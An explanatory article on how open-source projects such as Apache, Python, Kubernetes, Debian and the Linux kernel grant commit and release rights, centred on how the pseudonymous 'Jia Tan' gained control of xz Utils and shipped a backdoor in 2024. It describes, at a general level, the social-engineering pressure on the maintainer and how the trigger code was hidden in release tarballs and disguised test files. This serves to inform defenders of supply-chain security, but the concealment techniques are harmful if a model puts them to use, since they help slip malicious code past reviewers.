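# Open-source maintainer promotion and the 2024 xz Utils backdoor

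## What does an open-source maintainer control, and what is xz Utils?

Open-source software is software that anyone may study, use for any purpose, change and share. Anyone may also propose a change to the original, but only the project's maintainers, a much smaller group, can decide whether to accept it. Maintainers usually hold one or both of two rights. Commit access lets them change the official source code directly, and release rights let them build, sign and publish the version that users install. Projects tend to give these rights to people who have contributed well for a time, including some whom the existing maintainers know only through email.

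xz Utils is a set of file-compression tools found across Linux systems, and an attacker used this custom to get control of it. On 29 October 2021 someone using the name "Jia Tan" sent the project a first patch, a small and harmless configuration file. More useful patches followed. On 30 December 2022 Jia Tan put changes straight into the official code for the first time. On 24 February 2024 Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 with a backdoor inside, a hidden entrance that allowed the attacker to run commands on certain Linux servers without logging in. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, came across it while looking into a performance problem and warned the public on 29 March 2024, when the bad version was still mostly in test editions of Linux. These dates come from *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), a reconstruction from public emails and code history, which describes the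 case as apparently the first serious known attack of its kind on widely used open-source software.

### From a patch to a user's computer

To fix a crash, for example, a contributor with no rights in the project edits a private copy of the code and sends the difference, called a patch, to the maintainers. xz Utils took patches on a mailing list, while many projects take them as pull requests on GitHub, a website that hosts code. In a step called review, someone with commit access then reads the change, perhaps tests it, and accepts it, refuses it or asks for another version.

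A maintainer who ignores a proposed change blocks it as effectively as one who rejects it. *Weekend at Bernie's* (2026) surveyed 5,874 code repositories behind heavily used packages. It found 391 whose owners had never formally closed the project, but where outsiders still filed reports or fixes and nobody with the power to act responded. In 243 of those, people had opened at least one pull request in the past year and nobody had merged any. Some of the unmerged changes were security fixes.

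If the reviewer accepts the change, it goes into the repository, which holds the project's official code and its history. Anyone can look up who changed which line, and a maintainer who spots a mistake can reverse it. But a person with commit access can skip the earlier steps and add their own changes to the repository without anyone else's approval. Some projects require a second person to approve such changes, though a project with only one or two maintainers may have no second person to ask.

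Almost no users have the fix until someone with release rights publishes a new release. That person chooses a point in the code's history, gives it a version number, builds a release archive (a packaged file, often called a tarball), signs it with a cryptographic key and publishes it. The signature lets a downloader check who made the archive and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether the contents are safe. Both backdoored xz archives had valid signatures. The project's original maintainer, Lasse Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), confirmed in *xz backdoor* that Jia Tan had built and signed them.

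Most Linux users get their software from a distribution, an organisation such as Debian or Fedora that packages thousands of projects into one operating system. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) describes how distribution maintainers usually download code from the original project, which they call "upstream", adapt it to their system, check its licence and quality, and then provide security support for it. Each Debian package has a maintainer, a person or group who receives bug reports and is responsible for the package, although other people can also upload new versions. *Sources of Underproduction in Open Source Software* (2024) explains that upstream problems become problems for these packagers. Those problems can also reach Ubuntu, because Debian is its main source of packages.

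A packager can reject a new release and stay on the old version, or apply their own correction without waiting for upstream. Registries for particular programming languages, such as npm for JavaScript, have no packagers, so users get whatever the project's own account publishes. Packagers may not have time to use their power, though. *On Package Freshness in Linux Distributions* (2020) describes assessing new versions as very time-consuming. Packagers also face pressure to update because users want recent software.

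Debian deals with part of this by releasing in stages. New versions first enter an edition named "unstable", which *The XZ-factor*, from the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre (NCSC-NL), describes as meant for testing and unsuitable for production systems. They then move to "testing" and eventually to the stable edition that most servers run. Debian had xz 5.6.0 in unstable two days after its release and in testing by 5 March. The stages gave people time to run the software and notice something odd, even if nobody had read the code closely. The backdoor was discovered this way.

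At the end of the route, a user can delay an update or remove a package. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* describes an ideal system in which a user could also trace every piece of code back through each of these steps to its origin. Few users would try this, since most rely on the distribution. *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions* (2024) therefore treats a malicious package in a major distribution as a different class of problem from another fake package in an open registry, where people have already found thousands.

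### Two rights and two copies of the code

Someone can have commit access to a project without the right to publish releases. In a neglected project, a volunteer's security fix can be merged into the repository but never reach users because the only person who could publish a new version has left. *Weekend at Bernie's* counts 1,414 packages with little or no maintenance where exactly one account can publish. In xz Utils, Jia Tan was committing directly by the end of December 2022 but first built a release on 18 March 2023, eleven weeks later.

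The repository and the release archive can also differ. Some projects' archives are plain copies of the repository at a given moment, but projects with older build systems usually add generated scripts to the archive so that people can compile the program without first installing the tools that produce those scripts. Packagers therefore have no particular reason to be alarmed by a file that appears only in the archive.

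The attacker hid a necessary part of the backdoor in this gap. Freund warned on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2024) that one portion was "solely in the distributed tarballs". It was missing from the repository and from the source downloads that GitHub generates automatically. Other parts were in the repository, disguised as test files, but Collin notes that they were harmless without the trigger code, which was never committed. Someone who had read every line committed to xz Utils would therefore not have seen the code that activated the backdoor.

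Maintainers also control the project's website, the address that receives bug reports, and the servers that hold the code. In xz Utils, according to Collin, only he could access the main website and the project's own code server, while Jia Tan had access to what was on GitHub, including a subdomain that served as the xz home page. The project's contact address also forwarded mail to Jia Tan until 30 March 2024, the day after the backdoor was disclosed, so a private report sent there about a suspicious release would have reached the attacker.

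### What xz Utils does, and what relied on it

A dependency is software that another program needs in order to work. Programmers rarely write their own compression code. Instead, they use a library, a collection of ready-made functions that many programs share, and list it as a dependency so that the user's computer installs it automatically. The library may have its own dependencies, so a person who installs one program can easily end up with code from dozens of projects they have never heard of.

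xz Utils has two main parts: a command, `xz`, which compresses and decompresses files, and a library, liblzma, which lets other programs do the same. Collin designed the .xz file format between 2005 and 2008 with help from others. It makes files about 70% of the size that gzip, an older and very common tool, can manage. That is a worthwhile saving for anyone distributing large amounts of software, and the format spread to source code archives and to images of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora all adopted it for their own packages, though Fedora later switched to something else. On a system of that sort, the computer needs xz's format just to unpack the other software it installs.

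The dependency that mattered most to the attacker was OpenSSH's indirect dependency on liblzma. OpenSSH is the standard program for logging in to a remote Linux machine, and its server, sshd, listens for connections from the network. The OpenSSH developers did not build sshd to use liblzma. But Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora had modified it to work with libsystemd, a library from the software that starts and supervises services on those systems, and libsystemd depended on liblzma. As a result, code from a compression project was loaded into the program that decides who may log in. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS had not made this modification, so their versions of sshd did not have this dependency.

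### One maintainer

All this depended largely on Collin, who worked in his own time. In June 2022 he reminded the project's mailing list that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". It was part of the Tukaani Project, a small group of developers who had once put together a Linux distribution. No company backed the group. Collin opened an account for donations only in January 2025, about ten months after the backdoor became public.

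Software this important had so little support partly because an open-source program can gain users without gaining maintainers. Collin and his collaborators had placed liblzma in the public domain, so a company could build on it without paying or even telling him. The library was also mature and worked, so its users had little reason to wonder who maintained it.

In 2014, a flaw known as Heartbleed in OpenSSL, the library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, showed how thinly staffed an important project could be. The Linux Foundation, an industry body, helped commission a census of projects that might need help. Wheeler and Khakimov (2015), in *Open Source Software Projects Needing Security Investments*, combined automatically collected figures with an estimate of each program's exposure to attack, and then looked more closely at the candidates. One reviewer called xz "Vital" and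 noted that a small number of people did the work, in a comment that *Revisiting the 2015 open source census* (2026) recovers from the published data. xz scored 6 on a scale that went up to 13, which put it on row 254 of 428.

The score was low because the heaviest item in the formula, worth up to five points, was for having no contributors in the past twelve months, and the records for xz listed five contributors. According to *Revisiting the 2015 open source census*, these were all the same person. The formula was good at finding abandoned projects, but not projects with a tired maintainer who was still committing code. A second active contributor could only have made xz look healthier under this formula.

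However, the Open Source Security Foundation, which has taken over the census work, states on its page for the *Census I Whitepaper* (2015) that xz-utils was among the "riskiest" projects identified. Wheeler and Khakimov published two lists under that description, one taken directly from the scores and one they chose themselves using the scores as a guide. The second list most likely included xz. If so, the people who ran the census saw the danger even though their formula did not show it, and the warning still led to no lasting help for Collin.

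### How many projects are like this

Many open-source projects have only one maintainer. The website Open Source Security (2025) used data from ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of 11.8 million open-source projects, and found that about 7 million had a single maintainer. The catalogue had no maintainer count for another 4 million, so the share among projects with a known count is around nine in ten. Most of these are presumably tiny, with hardly any users. The figure for heavily used packages is more telling. Of the roughly 13,000 npm packages with over a million downloads in a month, about half had one maintainer.

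Unlike those npm packages, xz's liblzma is a system library, and registries for a programming language leave out most system libraries. To include them, *Tracking Down Software Cluster Bombs* (Tatschner, Heinl and colleagues, 2025) mapped an entire Linux distribution, NixOS, with 82,011 packages and 273,681 dependency links. The researchers ranked the packages by how much other software relied on them, directly or indirectly, and examined 165 of the top 200 by hand. The most common backer was a single person with no organisation that the researchers could identify, and only 15.7% of the projects had a company behind them.

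Tatschner and colleagues also counted core contributors, the people who together account for 80% of a project's commits, and found a median of six. This can overstate how many are still active, because the count covers a project's whole history and includes people who did a lot of work fifteen years ago and have since left.

*Weekend at Bernie's* has the most recent figures, from May 2026, and measures whether anybody would respond to a reported problem. Of its 5,874 repositories, 48.8% were clearly active, 20.2% were dormant, with little development but some sign of a person with the power to act, and 12.1% were dead. The remaining 18.9% couldn't be classified because nobody had filed anything in the past year. The 1,414 neglected packages with a single publishing account make up about 16% of the packages surveyed, a figure that excludes actively maintained packages with just one publisher.

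Many maintainers are also unpaid. Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* reports that 60% of maintainers were unpaid hobbyists in a survey by Tidelift, a company that pays some maintainers for their work. Only 24% did the work as part of a salaried job, according to *Survey finds compensation drives better open source software security behavior*. Collin's situation was ordinary, but an unusual amount of other software depended on xz.

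### Earned trust

A capable volunteer is very welcome to a maintainer in that position, but reviewing the volunteer's work is one more job. Earned trust means giving a contributor more rights and less checking because of their past work. A maintainer may read a stranger's first patch line by line, but by the fiftieth good one, a quick look can seem enough. A contributor with commit access no longer needs anyone to accept their changes, and one who also has release rights can decide what goes into the archive that distributions download.

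Maintainers have sensible reasons to work this way. Past work is evidence of skill and reliability, and a project gains little from a second maintainer if the first has to recheck everything the second does. The increase in rights is easy to date because someone has to change a setting or hand over a password. Checking usually declines gradually, and the maintainer may never have decided to check less.

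## How do open-source projects decide whom to trust with commit and release rights?

Most projects have no written rule for granting these rights. *How to Gain Commit Rights in Modern Top Open Source Communities?* (Tan, Gong and colleagues, 2024) examined the documentation of 734 of the most popular projects on GitHub and found only 43 that explained how a contributor could get commit access. These were mostly large projects, with a median of 180 committers (people with commit access) and a minimum of seven.

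The 43 rules mostly reward good code, useful code reviews and months of steady work. Some are exact. One project requires a list of five substantial pull requests that its maintainers accepted without changes, and another requires two medium-difficulty tasks and one hard one. Many leave more to the judgement of the existing committers.

### Votes at Apache and Python

Each of the hundreds of projects at the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit, is run by a Project Management Committee. The foundation's *Adding committers* describes a common process in which any committee member can nominate a contributor. The members discuss the person on a private mailing list, so that they can be frank, and then vote for a week. The nominee needs at least three votes in favour and no vetoes.

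Apache advises voters to consider how a candidate responds to criticism and whether they answer other people's questions and help with dull tasks. It also suggests judging skill by whether the candidate's patches "are easy to apply with only a cursory review". This is a sensible measure of competence, but a project that uses it may promote someone at about the time its reviewers have stopped reading that person's patches closely.

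The Python programming language has a core team whose members hold commit access and have authority over the project's website and servers. Under *PEP 13* (2018), a candidate needs at least two-thirds of the votes in a week-long poll of the team, and an elected steering council of five can veto the result. Candidates should have a record of contributions that didn't need extensive rewriting. According to *How to join the core team*, the poll hides who voted and shows the result only when it closes. The member who proposes a candidate usually becomes their mentor and watches their commits for a while after promotion.

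New core developers in Python get broad rights, which some people in the project have seen as a problem. In *RFC*, a 2017 proposal to change the promotion process, a core developer complained that a contributor goes in one step from "no power" to "can do anything on any part of the project", and thought this was why the position had become too hard to reach. Python added 16 core developers in 2010 but only three to eight a year from 2018 to 2023, according to pythondev's *CPython Core Developers*.

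### Smaller steps and narrower rights

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, promotes contributors in steps, an arrangement sometimes called a trust ladder. The first role in its *Community membership* document is member, which requires several contributions and the support of two existing reviewers. A reviewer needs a history of writing and reviewing code in one part of the project. An approver, who can accept changes, should be a highly experienced reviewer in that part. Most of these roles apply to only one subproject, so an approver for one has no special power over the others.

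Kubernetes records who holds which role in files in the repository. To become a reviewer on the documentation team, a person opens a pull request that adds their username to the list of reviewers, and an existing approver decides whether to accept it. Kubernetes also requires two separate comments before anyone can merge a change to its documentation, one from a reviewer and one from an approver. As long as two different people write these comments, an approver cannot add a change that nobody else has accepted, as Jia Tan could in xz Utils.

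*Maintainer's toolbox* (Kozlowski, 2023) describes a Linux kernel maintainer as someone who applies the patches they receive and sends them on to the maintainer above, who may be Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator, or someone in between. Each maintainer controls their own copy of the code, but their changes go further only if the person above chooses to pull them, which means copying them into the next repository up. A kernel maintainer can therefore have a great deal of influence without being able to write to Torvalds's repository.

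Linux kernel development depends heavily on personal trust. Torvalds cannot read every line that arrives from dozens of experienced maintainers, and the arrangement is meant to spare him from having to. But he, or anyone else who pulls changes from other maintainers, can stop pulling from someone at any time, without a vote or a change to any settings.

Debian has the most elaborate entrance procedure of the five. Uploading Debian Developers have something close to release rights, since they can upload a new version of any package in the distribution, according to Debian's *New Members Corner*. Applicants should already have maintained packages for at least six months, either through a sponsor, an existing member who checks and uploads each package for them, or as Debian Maintainers, who have narrower upload rights.

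Under Debian's *Applicant's Checklist*, a Developer who has worked with the applicant sends a signed email in support. Another member, the Application Manager, then checks the applicant's identity and asks for their views on free software. The applicant must apply Debian's procedures to concrete situations, submit examples of their work and answer questions about it. A separate group checks the Application Manager's report for formal problems, and the Debian Account Managers make the final decision, sometimes after a phone call.

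Debian describes these tests as part of its quality assurance, meant to show that applicants can do the work well and keep doing it. It also acknowledges that the rights require a great deal of trust, but most of the tests would detect incompetence more easily than dishonesty.

Projects also differ in whether they grant commit and release rights together. At the Eclipse Foundation, another large host of open-source projects, a new committer gets nearly all rights within a project at once, including the ability to change the official code, configure the servers that build it and put the results on the download server. The foundation's *Becoming an Eclipse Committer* notes that committer status applies to one project at a time.

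### What the projects know about a person's identity

Debian and the Linux kernel both check identity through cryptographic keys. A contributor creates a key, and existing project members sign it to vouch that it belongs to that contributor. Debian requires signatures from at least two Developers, and its *Applying to Become a Member* advises applicants to meet one in person. *Getting a kernel.org account*, the instructions for joining the kernel's main server, also requires signatures from two people with active accounts. Normally, only maintainers and other prominent developers can apply for a kernel.org account.

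Under the kernel's instructions, signers vouch for a person they have worked with and don't check government documents. If they cannot meet, they can hold a video call and confirm the person's identity by appearance or by talking about patches and discussions they shared. The instructions tell signers to insist on a webcam and watch for deepfakes, because attackers would want a place in the kernel's set of trusted keys.

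A call like this can show that the person on screen did the earlier work, but not that the name is real. Someone who had worked under an invented name for two years would also remember the patches and discussions.

The keys are more useful against outsiders who pretend to be a maintainer. Since attackers broke into kernel.org's core systems in 2011, the principle has been to trust the developers rather than the infrastructure, according to the *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide*. Yet Linux Pro Magazine's *Zack's Kernel News* quotes Torvalds as strongly preferring, but not requiring, signed requests from maintainers who use kernel.org.

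Apache wants committees to discuss a candidate by name instead of by GitHub username, and suggests asking for a real name before the vote if nobody knows it. This only has to be the name the person uses in email, not their full legal name. Python asks for account details after a successful vote. Kubernetes lists contributions, experience and sponsors as requirements for its roles, but no identity check.

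### How people lose their rights

Keeping these rights is often easier than getting them. The Python project may ask core developers who have made no significant contribution for two years to become inactive, and makes them inactive if they don't reply. Inactive developers lose commit access but can return to active status whenever they start contributing again. Removing someone against their will requires at least four votes in favor if all five council members vote.

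Kubernetes is stricter about inactivity. In July 2023 it shortened the time before it treats a member as inactive from 18 months to 12, as Saggu (2023) announced in *Updates to Kubernetes Org Membership Requirements*. An audit had found more than 600 members who had contributed nothing for a year. In an earlier clean-up, Kubernetes had announced the removal of 146 of its 1,335 members. A third of the 146 had been owners, whom the project's files list as reviewers or approvers. Inactive owners can disrupt the review and approval of changes.

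In guidance for projects still joining it, the Apache Software Foundation tells committers that there is no penalty for inactivity and that they can pick up where they left off. In the Linux kernel project, most keys have an expiry date. Account holders get three reminders before that date, and the usual tools reject new signatures made with the key after it. Debian's Account Managers can remove accounts as well as create them.

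Removing unused rights is worthwhile because an attacker could take over an account its owner no longer checks. But it doesn't stop an infiltrator who does good work to gain access for a later attack. Jia Tan was one of the most active people in xz Utils, so no inactivity rule would have applied.

### When there is nobody to hold a vote

All these procedures require a project to already have several trusted people. Apache requires three favourable votes, Kubernetes requires two sponsors, and Debian and the kernel require two signatures. A project with a single maintainer could not follow any of these rules.

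Projects without formal procedures usually hand over access informally. A contributor sends useful patches for a while, and eventually the tired maintainer finds it easier to give them access than to keep merging their work by hand. The maintainer alone decides what to check and whether to ask for the contributor's name. Because the maintainer is also the person who most needs the help, they are poorly placed to judge the contributor. In a vote at Apache, at least some of the voters will have less to gain from approving the candidate.

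Jazzband tried to solve the shortage of maintainers by letting anyone who joined push code to its shared projects and merge pull requests. Jannis Leidel founded it in 2015 as a shared home on GitHub for Python projects. Jazzband's *FAQ* explains that some of the original authors could not manage when people volunteered to help. People joined by logging in with a GitHub account. In its launch announcement, Jazzband (2015) asked members to "assume positive intent".

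Jazzband lasted ten years. By the time it announced its closure in March 2026, it had attracted 3,135 members, hosted 84 projects and published 1,312 releases (Jazzband, 2026). People download the projects that passed through it more than 150 million times a month. Publishing was never as open as committing, because Leidel had to handle every project transfer, every appointment of a project lead and every change to permissions on PyPI, the registry from which Python users install packages.

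Leidel closed Jazzband partly because it no longer seemed safe to give push access to everyone who joined. Jazzband was designed on the assumption that the worst thing a member would do was merge the wrong pull request by accident. Leidel's safety concern came mainly from a flood of AI-generated pull requests and issues, and the announcement also mentioned the xz backdoor as an example of someone malicious filling the gap left by a burnt-out maintainer. The closure was a judgement about risk, since the announcement does not report any member deliberately misusing their access.

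Jazzband had other problems besides safety. Volunteers who offered to share the administration tended to step back after a while, plans for more funding failed, and projects had started to leave. Leidel recognised the irony that a scheme for relieving lone maintainers had made one person a single point of failure for 71 projects. Jazzband's *Wind-Down Plan* (2026) allowed June to December 2026 for moving the projects elsewhere. Some have moved to Django Commons, a similar group with five administrators, which Leidel says solved the governance problem from the start.

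### Who becomes a committer

Researchers have used old emails and code histories to work out which contributors projects promote. Most of these studies treat a person's first direct commit as the date of promotion. They therefore reveal little about release rights, because the code history has no similarly clear record of when someone gains them.

Bird and colleagues (2007), in *Open Borders?*, studied the Apache web server, the Postgres database and Python. They used survival analysis, a statistical method for modeling the time until an event, to estimate how a contributor's chance of promotion changed with time in the project. The chance rose at first and then fell. Technical skill and social reputation both improved it, and a history of submitting patches had a very strong effect in Apache and Python.

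Mani, Sinha and Sinha (2011) studied Eclipse in *Entering the circle of trust*. According to Tan and colleagues, the study found that people earned trust mainly by contributing before they had commit access. A contributor's employer also mattered, but less.

*Developer Initiation and Social Interactions in OSS*, by Gharehyazie, Posnett and colleagues, describes how one contributor earned commit rights to Pluto, an Apache project. In August 2006, a university student, called John in the paper, wrote to the project's mailing list and offered to help. The committers welcomed John but kept the right to decide what went in. By March 2007, after submitting 33 patches, John suggested that committing directly might be easier for everyone. A committer replied that the decision depended at least as much on community involvement as on code, and encouraged John to talk more on the list. John became a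 committer in August 2007.

Gharehyazie and colleagues also found an emphasis on communication in six Apache projects. Their models covered 122 people who had become committers after at least three months of activity on a mailing list. Two-way exchanges, in which people replied to the contributor or the contributor replied to them, predicted promotion better than patches did. Adding data about patches didn't improve the predictions enough to justify including it. Using only the first three months of email, the models identified future committers with good accuracy, and they did nearly as well with only the first month.

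This may partly reflect Apache's culture, since Apache openly tells its projects to value the community more than the code. Tan and colleagues compared Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser, with Terraform, a tool the company HashiCorp created for managing cloud servers. They found a different result in Terraform, where the number of people a contributor communicated with made no significant difference.

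The strongest predictor of promotion in both projects was the share of a contributor's pull requests that maintainers merged. A one-unit increase in this share went with a 71% higher chance of promotion at any given time in Node.js and an 89% higher chance in Terraform. Writing more commits and reviewing more pull requests also predicted promotion in both. Working for a company went with a 70% higher chance in Terraform but had no significant effect in Node.js. Node.js contributors who posted more offensive comments were slightly more likely to gain commit access, although many projects' rules require politeness. Tan and colleagues suggest that many leading open-source developers are blunt.

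In the popular projects that Tan and colleagues examined, typically less than 2% of those who started without commit access ever gained it. The projects are less selective than this suggests, because many contributors send one fix and never want anything more. Those who did gain access often did so fairly quickly, with a median wait of five months in Node.js and ten in Terraform. The chance of promotion fell the longer someone had been involved. This may be because projects recognise good contributors early, or because the people who remain unpromoted are mostly those who never wanted the job.

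Jia Tan waited about 14 months between the first patch and the first direct commit to xz Utils, a small project with one exhausted maintainer. That is longer than the median wait at Node.js or Terraform, both large projects, and slightly longer than John waited at Pluto. A minimum waiting period of a few months would therefore not have stopped the attacker.

Gharehyazie and colleagues also noticed that contributors talked steadily more before their promotion and, in many of the projects, less straight afterwards. The drop may be innocent, since a new committer no longer has to persuade anyone to apply a patch. But contributors do seem to know what earns promotion and do more of it as they get closer. Someone who wants commit access in order to misuse it can learn to do the same.

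### The case for promotion by merit

Apache's advice defends promoting people early. Its projects keep a full history of their code and can reverse a new committer's mistakes, so inviting someone too soon carries "very little risk". If a project waits too long, the person may get frustrated and leave for good. Apache adds that setting the bar too high has eventually killed many projects. Projects that depend on volunteers are far more familiar with this danger than with the danger of promoting someone too soon.

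The argument that bad changes can be reversed is a good one for mistakes. It is weaker for sabotage, because someone has to notice a bad change before reversing it, and a saboteur will try to hide it. It also applies much better to commit access than to release rights, because a maintainer can undo a commit in a minute but cannot undo what a published release has already done on other people's computers.

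Promotion by merit is also cheap, and unpaid maintainers could hardly afford any other method. A company that hires a programmer pays for interviews and references and still has to guess how the person will work. Open-source maintainers can read months of the candidate's work, which they wanted anyway, and see how the candidate behaved when a reviewer told them they were wrong.

The same approach lets in strangers without credentials, whom an employer might never have considered. John, a student whom nobody at Pluto appears to have known, got in after a year of public work. Apache encourages its projects to promote people who write documentation, support users or organise events, as well as programmers. However, the advantage for company employees in Terraform suggests that merit isn't the only factor.

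Allowing pseudonyms can protect contributors who don't want to publish their legal names. They may have an employer who dislikes outside work, a harasser who would search for them, or a government that would punish them for working on privacy software. Under rules like Apache's, colleagues can judge these people by their work and conduct. Strictly requiring official documents would exclude some of them and make volunteers examine and store passports.

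## How did "Jia Tan" become a maintainer of xz Utils?

Lasse Collin, the sole maintainer of xz Utils, gave Jia Tan maintainer permissions one at a time as Jia Tan's record of good work grew. There was no vote or application, and the project had nobody else who could have objected. *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, by Google researcher Russ Cox, dates most of these steps.

### From the first patch to the project website

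Jia Tan sent a first patch in October 2021 and a second a month later, for a problem that apparently kept repeated builds of the software from giving identical results. According to *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025), Jia Tan soon began reviewing other people's patches and did a reasonable job even on fairly complicated ones. Collin first merged a change by Jia Tan on 7 February 2022, which added a few checks for missing data to liblzma.

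By September 2022 Jia Tan was telling the mailing list what version 5.4.0 would include and when to expect it. Jia Tan gained formal rights after that, starting with membership of the project's GitHub organisation, a shared account that owns its repositories.

| Right | Date | Months after first patch | Who granted it | Check on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches merged into the official code | 7 February 2022 | 3 | Collin | Collin reviewed the patches |
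| Membership of the GitHub organisation | 28 October 2022 | 12 | Apparently Collin | Past work only |
| Shared address for bug reports | 30 November 2022 | 13 | Collin | Past work only |
| Direct commits | 30 December 2022 (first known use) | 14 | Apparently Collin | Past work only |
| Building and signing releases | 18 March 2023 (first known use) | 17 | Apparently Collin | Past work only |
| Contact for automated bug-finding | 20 March 2023 | 17 | Jia Tan changed the setting | None |
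| Project website | 19 January 2024 | 27 | Jia Tan moved the site; Collin presumably redirected the web address | None |

Collin does not ask Jia Tan for a legal name, a video call or a reference in any of the public emails. They also talked off the mailing list, so he may have asked there and got a convincing answer. Collin has not yet published the article he promised about how the backdoor got into the releases.

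Jia Tan could largely take the last two rights in the table without being offered them. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service, tests open-source programs with malformed input and reports any crashes to a listed contact. Jia Tan became that contact for xz two days after publishing a first release. In June 2023 someone called "Hans Jansen" contributed code that used ifunc, a feature the backdoor later relied on, to let liblzma pick the fastest version of a checksum function when a program starts. Collin reworked the code and Jia Tan merged it. In July Jia Tan switched ifunc off in the OSS-Fuzz tests, for a technical reason that may have been genuine.

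The project's website moved in January 2024 after a request on GitHub. Przymus and Durieux found that most people active in the project at that time had credible GitHub histories, but that the account behind this request did not.

Przymus and Durieux disagree with Cox about two of the dates. They say Jia Tan created the GitHub organisation on 12 December 2022 and made a first release the next day. In Cox's timeline, Jia Tan joined the organisation in October, before that creation date, and Collin built a release as late as 11 January 2023. The table follows Cox, but the disagreement over the organisation matters because whoever creates a GitHub organisation starts out as its owner.

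### How long it took

Jia Tan began committing directly 14 months after submitting a first patch. The first release under Jia Tan's name came about 17 months after that patch, and the backdoored release about 28 months after it. The attacker therefore had commit access for almost as long as it had taken to earn it, and committed nothing known to be malicious until the last few weeks.

Other accounts give anything from ten months to three years, mostly because they count from or to different events. The three-year figure works if the plan began when someone created the "JiaT75" GitHub account, on 26 January 2021. That date comes from Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, which dates the first patch to October 2021 in one passage and September in another. *Beneath the Mask* (Nealon, 2025) counts ten months, from late January 2022, when the first change Jia Tan wrote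 entered the code, to December, when Jia Tan first merged a pull request without anyone else's review. Przymus and Durieux give 2.6 years from first patch to discovery, but their dates are 29 months apart, or about 2.4 years.

### The emails from "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens"

In April 2022, someone using the name "Jigar Kumar" began complaining on the xz mailing list that a patch by Jia Tan had not been merged. Cox dates the first complaint to 22 April, but the message headers reprinted by Securelist show 27 and 28 April. Kumar praised the patch and predicted that users would wait years for it because xz rarely released new versions.

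On 19 May "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained XZ for Java, Collin's sister project to XZ Utils. Collin apologised for being slow. He wrote that Jia Tan had been helping him off the mailing list and "might have a bigger role in the future", and that something had to change because his resources were clearly too limited.

Kumar's tone got worse on 7 June, when he wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer and that the current one had "lost interest or doesn't care to maintain anymore". Collin answered the next day that he had not lost interest, but that his ability to care had been limited, "mostly due to longterm mental health issues". In the same email, he called xz an unpaid hobby project. The essay *a microcosm of the interactions in open source projects* (2024) calls the reply heartbreaking and treats the exchange as typical of how users wear maintainers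 down.

The complaints continued after the reply. "Right now you choke your repo," Kumar wrote on 14 June. A week later Ens expressed sympathy about Collin's health, then used it to argue that he should give up one of the two projects, telling him to be aware of his own limits because "the community desires more". On 22 June Kumar publicly asked Jia Tan, "Why can't you commit this yourself?"

Collin replied on 29 June that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already" and that some change in maintainership was under way. According to Securelist, Kumar had sent six messages across two threads, and Ens had sent two.

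### Did the pressure work?

Collin had merged a commit by Jia Tan in February, under the name "jiat75", and had accepted four of Jia Tan's patches by the time Kumar first complained. Many accounts still treat these emails as the cause of the handover, partly because of a coincidence of dates. Nealon quotes a widely read history by the software engineer Evan Boehs, which puts Jia Tan's first commit to xz three days after the emails demanding another maintainer. This makes it look as if Collin gave in at once, but that commit, on 10 June, was only the first to carry the name "Jia Tan" in full.

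Collin had also raised the idea of a bigger role on 19 May, nearly three weeks before anyone on the list demanded a new maintainer. In another email he wrote that he had long been thinking about finding a co-maintainer or giving the projects away, but that it was hard to find someone with the skills, the time and a lasting interest. Jia Tan appeared to have all of these. Jia Tan did not join the GitHub organisation until four months after the emails stopped at the end of June, and the first direct commit came two months later.

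However, Collin's wording changed in those weeks. In May he said Jia Tan "might" have a bigger role, on 8 June he said "perhaps" and "we'll see", and by 29 June he said the change was already in progress. He was already under pressure in May, because Kumar had been complaining since April and Collin made the remark in a reply to Ens. The emails also made Collin's slowness public, so sharing the work would have looked responsible.

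More real people also wanted things from xz that year. Przymus and Durieux counted eight new names on the mailing list during this phase, on top of 29 earlier ones. They also counted 65 commits that included thanks for somebody's help, compared with a median of 16 in previous years. Collin would have had more to deal with in 2022 even if Kumar and Ens had never written.

The pressure probably brought the handover forward and made it feel less like Collin's own choice, but it seems unlikely to have been enough by itself. Collin would have had nobody to hand anything to if a capable volunteer had not already been at work. Since he was tired and had such a volunteer, he might well have shared the project a few months later even without the complaints.

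### Was Collin careless?

The day after the backdoor became public, Debian developer Russ Allbery wrote in *Re: Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024) that it was a "sad irony" that Collin had followed the usual advice for overloaded maintainers. They are told to add a co-maintainer, and not to hold up work because they lack the time to check everything in detail. Allbery added that this kind of outcome is exactly why many maintainers refuse to share a project, and why others then have to copy it and start a rival version.

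Lasse Collin kept some control over the project. He kept the main website and code server to himself, stayed involved in the code, and sometimes overruled Jia Tan. In early 2023 he reverted one of Jia Tan's changes within days because he disliked it, and he went on correcting other changes for as long as they worked together.

Nealon counted 24 pull requests that Jia Tan merged without review by anyone else. A stricter maintainer might have insisted on reviewing every change first, but Collin had given out commit access so that he would have less to review, and the work he saw was mostly good.

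### What the account contributed

Jia Tan wrote 17.4% of all commits in the xz repository, according to Nealon, although the account was active for only about an eighth of the project's history. The main branch has 2,854 commits, so Jia Tan's share is roughly 500.

Most of Jia Tan's work was routine. Przymus and Durieux classified every line that Jia Tan changed and found more documentation and translation than program code. Jia Tan wrote much of that code in 2022, then spent 2023 mainly on upkeep: the build system, automated tests, translations, release announcements and answers to users on GitHub. These jobs take up a maintainer's free time and attract little scrutiny. Przymus and Durieux suspect that Jia Tan used automatic translation or copied from other projects, because there were so many languages. Collin checked the translation files after the attack and found them in order.

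Collin reviewed the other commits one at a time, starting with those from December 2022, and published his notes on the Tukaani website. His most common verdict was "OK", often with a note about something he had tidied up afterwards. One test leaked memory, and one set of new options worked, but in an odd and complicated way. Collin thought some of the additions Jia Tan wanted in the library were useless, but gave in after Jia Tan kept insisting. The notes make Jia Tan seem like a useful, somewhat stubborn junior colleague. Collin found no preparation for the backdoor before January 2024. Przymus and Durieux count eight malicious commits.

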